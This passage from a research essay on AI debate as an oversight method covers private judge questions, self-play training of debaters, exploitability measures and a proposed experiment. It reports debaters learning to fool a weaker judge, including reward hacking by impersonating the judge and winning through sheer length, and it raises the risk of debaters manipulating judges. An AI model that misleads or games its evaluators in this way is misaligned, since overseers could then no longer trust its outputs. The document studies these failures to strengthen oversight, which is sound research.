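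Bob's work depends heavily on stability. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and Bob's work grows with the inverse square of the accuracy he needs. In the natural argument for the dispute over 1,024 steps, Alice claims at each of ten levels that both halves are correct, which gives ρ = 2. Her guaranteed reward is then 1/2,048, and the accuracy alone multiplies Bob's work by more than four million. Checking all 1,024 steps would take less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves work only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level. Bob's work also grows exponentially with that number, so the protocol saves work only in very large arguments.

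### What secrecy costs

In an open debate, the debaters share a transcript, so Bob can quote Alice's statement and explain what is wrong with it. If the judge questions them privately, Bob sees only his own questions and can't respond to Alice, so the judge has to find every contradiction by comparing their replies. This works for fingerprints, where the judge compares two numbers, but it is much less promising for arguments in prose, because a weak judge may not recognize that two statements conflict.

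The loss also affects safety. Irving and colleagues worry that a capable AI system might manipulate the judge through its statements. One safeguard is that the other debater can win by exposing the attempt, but it can't see an attempt made on a private channel. Secret questions would also conflict with their proposal to share activations, since a debater's activations may reveal what the judge has asked it.

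The judge can recover some of this by publishing everything after the debaters have given all the answers that a secret is used to test. Bob can then object to anything Alice said. If his objections require new tests, the judge needs new secrets.

The wording of a question can also reveal the judge's secret. Alice learns nothing about the secret point from the random lines in the algebraic protocols, but this isn't guaranteed for questions in ordinary language. If Bob has just disputed the sales figures for 2019 and the judge asks Alice whether she is sure about 2019, she knows which figures the judge is checking. A careful judge would ask her for the figures for every year and compare only one of them with Bob's. Asking for a polynomial along a whole line hides the secret point in the same way, and both methods require a longer answer.

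When the judge questions fresh copies, it should ask for a balance in the same words whether that balance is disputed or is one of the three that determine the disputed one. Otherwise a copy could give one answer when the balance is disputed and another when it is used to check a disputed one.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

In refereed learning, two competing provers help a learner choose between two AI models. The learner plays the judge's role and may not know how either model works. Canetti and colleagues give the example of models that predict how proteins interact, where finding the true answer for a single case may require an expensive laboratory experiment.

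The inputs are strings of d bits. If a model is either right or wrong on each input, the learner picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, except with a small probability that it can set. With ε = 0.1, if the better model errs on 1% of inputs, the chosen one errs on at most 1.1%. The learner checks the true answer for only one input and exchanges (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(d) bits with the provers, where poly(d) is some fixed power of d. With a single prover, it would have to check almost every input to get a comparable guarantee.

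The learner only needs to study inputs on which the models disagree, since the others count equally against both. Those inputs may be so rare that random sampling would never find one. The learner therefore has the provers help it draw a random sample of them:

- To find the total probability of a set of inputs, the learner asks one prover for the total and for the totals of the two halves. The other prover points to a half whose total is false, if there is one. After d halvings, the learner can check a single input.
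- To draw a sample, the learner puts the inputs in a fixed order and picks a random number between 0 and 1. The provers name the input at which the running total of probabilities passes that number, and the learner checks the totals on either side.

Each prover then reports what it claims is the true answer for each sampled input. If they disagree on any input, the learner investigates one disagreement itself and from then on believes the prover who was right. One experiment is enough because one of the provers is honest.

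In these steps, the learner can announce its random choices as it makes them. The honest prover reports the correct values either way, and any false value leads to a disagreement. The learner only has to make its choices after the two models are fixed, because otherwise a developer could train a model to do well on exactly the sampled inputs. The protocol therefore needs only late coins, even though it examines a set of inputs far too large for the learner to read.

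If some errors are worse than others, the factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε. The learner must also be able to choose which true answer to look up. If it only receives random examples with their true answers, it needs at least 1/η of them to come within η of the better model's average loss.

The provers may need time exponential in d. Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general, because a faster protocol with the same kind of guarantee could decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable. The provers can work efficiently in special cases, for instance if each model depends on only about log d of the input bits and everyone knows which bits those are.

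## Training debaters for a game with hidden information

The theorems about refereed games assume both provers play optimal mixed strategies, but they don't give a way for an AI system to find them. The usual proposal is self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the moves that won. In games with hidden information, self-play can run forever without settling on a good strategy, although recent methods have made this much less of a problem in board games. Training debaters is also difficult because the judge can be wrong about who won.

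### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by always switching to the move that beats its previous one. It plays rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. However long it trains, its current strategy is a single move, which the right opponent can beat every time. But over the whole run it has played each move a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average.

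The claim-or-concede game, in which only the yes-prover sees the coin, has a similar cycle. If the no-prover accepts everything, the yes-prover learns to bluff. The no-prover then learns to challenge, the yes-prover learns to stop bluffing, and the no-prover goes back to accepting. A debater trained this way would alternate between lying and being honest, and its final behavior would depend on when the developer stopped training.

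In this game, even the average strategy is slightly off. If each prover always replies to the other's latest strategy, the yes-prover spends half of the run bluffing every time the coin shows 0, whereas the optimal strategy bluffs only a third of those times.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, corrects this by having each player reply to the average of everything its opponent has played. The players' averages then approach optimal strategies in any two-player zero-sum game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out two drawbacks in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*: every step requires training a complete new reply, and the good strategy is the average, not the latest version. To play the average, a debater would have to pick one of its old versions at random before each debate and use it throughout.

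### Keeping a tally of regrets

Counterfactual regret minimization makes smaller adjustments. At each information set, the player keeps a running total, for every possible answer, of how much more it would have won by always giving that answer there. It weights each amount it adds by the probability that the coins and the opponent's choices lead to that point, leaving out the probability of its own earlier choices. It then picks among the answers with positive totals, with probability proportional to those totals.

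When the coin shows 0, for example, claiming instead of conceding raises the yes-prover's chance of winning by 1/2 if the no-prover accepts, and lowers it by 1/4 if the no-prover challenges. These effects cancel on average if the no-prover accepts a third of all claims, which is its optimal rate. If it accepts more often, the yes-prover's total for bluffing grows, so the yes-prover bluffs more, and the no-prover's totals start to favor challenging.

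The latest strategies may still swing back and forth, but their averages approach optimal play. The method works very well if the computer can store a total for every information set. In larger games, a neural network has to estimate the totals from sampled plays, and those estimates can be very noisy.

### Damping the cycle

Policy gradient methods adjust a network directly toward answers that have won, so in their simplest form they can cycle as well. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, damps the cycle. Its next strategy π is the one that maximizes

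expected winnings − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The middle term pulls π toward a fixed strategy ρ, called the magnet, which is often the uniform mixture. The last term keeps π close to the current strategy πₜ, and a smaller η means smaller steps.

In rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and step size η = 0.1, a strategy that slightly favors one move circles the equal mixture if there is no magnet. Its distance from the mixture grows by about 0.17% per step, or roughly fivefold in 1,000 steps. With a magnet of strength α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.8% per step and almost vanishes over the same 1,000 steps. But if η is above about 0.6, the distance grows even with that magnet, so the developer has to match the step size to the magnet's strength.

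The magnet also distorts the result whenever the optimal strategy differs from ρ, so developers weaken the pull during training. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved that a policy gradient method can approach an equilibrium of the game with such a pull. The guarantee covers the best strategy found so far, which need not be the last one.

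### Measuring failure by exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from optimal play. If P is the yes-prover's probability of winning, then

exploitability = ½ · [max over yes′ of P(yes′, no) − min over no′ of P(yes, no′)]

Here yes and no are the trained strategies, and yes′ and no′ are the best replies to them. If the yes-prover never bluffs and the no-prover always accepts, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/2, so the exploitability is 1/8. For the average of the four-step cycle, the probabilities are 5/8 and 9/16, so the exploitability is 1/32. At the optimum, both probabilities are 7/12, so the exploitability is zero.

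The formula also shows how far the provers can be from optimal play while the referee's verdict remains reliable. The amounts by which the two provers fall short of their best guarantees add up to twice the exploitability. So if a yes-prover could guarantee winning with probability 2/3 and the exploitability is below 1/12, its trained strategy wins with probability above 1/2 against any opponent.

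Win rates against earlier versions of the same model are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, every new version beats the one before it, but none is harder to exploit. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used such win rates to measure their debaters' skill in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, so their results don't show how exploitable those debaters are.

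### Results from board games

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods on five games small enough that they could compute exploitability exactly. One was a version of liar's dice, and the others were variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets. They tried 50 settings of each method on each game, with three runs per setting, and then repeated the five best settings with ten new runs each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

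Three general policy gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent, did best and performed about equally well. The method based on fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and the one based on counterfactual regret minimization was uncompetitive in every game. A fourth policy gradient method, built around regularization, also usually did worse than those three.

This is good evidence that simple self-play can work with the right settings, especially a stronger push toward random play than developers normally use. It is weaker evidence against the older approaches, because four of the five games are similar, only one method from each older approach was tested, and the researchers who tuned those methods expected them to lose. The researchers also say that their experiments do not establish their hypothesis.

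Stratego is far larger, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program, Ataraxos, that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training took a week on 16 processors and cost a few thousand dollars. It starts with large steps and a strong pull toward random play, and gradually reduces both. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped randomizing enough, which often made it easy to exploit.

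*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by plain policy gradient self-play to play a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It played best with a running average of its network's parameters. The convergence theorems don't cover this kind of averaging, because they average strategies rather than parameters.

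Nobody has computed the exploitability of these programs. The match against Niemeijer was a partial test, since he had three weeks to look for weaknesses in an opponent he knew would not adapt, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. A program trained to beat Ataraxos might still find a weakness he missed.

### What debate shares with these games

A debate with private questions would also be a zero-sum game in which neither player sees everything, so the same training methods could apply. Practice would take much more compute, because every debate needs several long answers from a large language model, whereas Ataraxos learned from 163 million games in a fast simulator.

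The more serious difference is the rule for winning. A Stratego player wins by capturing the flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move, which a program can check without error. A refereed game also has an exact rule, which provably favors the prover who is right. But the judge in an AI debate is a person or a model that can make mistakes, and two debaters could reach zero exploitability by becoming perfectly skilled at misleading the judge. Developers therefore need evidence that the judge's verdicts are correct, in addition to low exploitability.

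Debate could be easier than Stratego in one respect. Strong Stratego players must randomize, but in Kol and Raz's protocols the prover who is right reports the true values, and the only randomness needed comes from the referee's questions. This honest strategy is pure and never has to change in response to the opponent, so cycles in training need not disrupt it. Designers of private questions have good reason to prefer such protocols to games like claim-or-concede, where optimal play includes bluffing.

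### Hiding one statement at a time

Debate experiments have come closest to hiding information by changing the order of turns. In simultaneous turns, both debaters write before either reads the other's statement for that round, whereas sequential turns let the second debater read the first one's statement before answering.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two as part of a study of nine tasks with 128 questions each and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found no significant difference in a small experiment with 100 grade-school math problems, but they suspect the problems were too easy for the structure of the debate to matter. Kenton and colleagues also report that Khan, Hughes and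 colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the judge ask questions in every round and saw no improvement with either human or model judges.

These results say little about private questions. Simultaneous turns hide a statement only until the round ends, and the judge never gets answers to a question that one debater hasn't seen. The debaters in the comparisons of turn order were also following prompts and had not trained against each other, whereas the theory concerns optimal play. (Papers on debate often mention "information asymmetry", but this usually means that the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot.)

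More recent work does train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model played both Alice, who solved math problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions, before a weaker judge. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Her accuracy held steady when she trained with Bob, but without him it later fell as she learned to fool the judge, for instance by impersonating it.

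The researchers also looked for cycles by matching versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Both improved early, and after about 40% of the run the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. All the opponents came from the same run, so a strategy that training never discovered might still beat them. The judge's weaknesses caused more trouble than cycles did. In early tests without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length.

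In these debates, Bob read Alice's whole solution, and only the debaters' private reasoning stayed hidden. The judge gave eight independent verdicts, and Alice's reward was the share that favored her. The randomness in the verdicts entered only after both debaters had finished, so it was equivalent to a coin flipped at the end of the game.

The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques brought no significant further gain. The method works backwards from the judge's verdicts, like the depth-first search of an open game, so it would not work for private questions.

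### An experiment with private questions

No study published by October 2026 appears to have trained or tested language-model debaters with private questions or a hidden judge seed (the random string from which the judge derives its questions). The closest proposal is to cross-examine copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which either debater can start a cross-examination at any point.

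A direct test would train the same starting model in three versions of a debate:

1. Both debaters see every question and answer, and the judge publishes its seed at the start.
2. Both see every question and answer, but the judge conceals its seed until the end.
3. Each debater sees only its own questions and answers until the end, and the judge conceals its seed.

The second version is needed because the theory predicts that hiding the judge's coins from both debaters has a different effect from hiding messages from one of them. All three versions should use the same tasks, judge and training budget, and the judge should read the same number of words in each.

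The dispute over a million account balances would be a suitable task, because a program can compute the right answer and the judge cannot read the whole state. Disputes about long written reports could then show whether any benefit carries over to prose. The debaters should be clearly better at the task than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate between untrained models helps only if the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. It would also be worth repeating the test with human judges, because the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests they may respond differently.

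The first measure is how often the judge reaches the correct verdict. The experiment would need about 900 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in this rate from 80% to 85%. It would usually need fewer if every version used the same questions.

The second measure is exploitability. The researchers would freeze each trained debater and train several new opponents to beat it, giving them only the information that the game allows. The strongest opponent's win rate is a lower bound on the debater's exploitability, since a better opponent might exist. In a small version of the game with a few accounts and short answers, the researchers could compute exploitability exactly, as Rudolph and colleagues did, and check how close the trained opponents come to the best possible opponent.

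They should also ask each debater to guess the other's questions. A debater that guesses better than chance has learned something from the wording of its own questions, so the channel is not fully private.

If private questions made the judge more accurate but new opponents still beat the debaters easily, the gain might disappear with further training. If new opponents could not easily beat the debaters but the judge was no more accurate, the researchers would have to improve the questions or the judge, because better play would not help.
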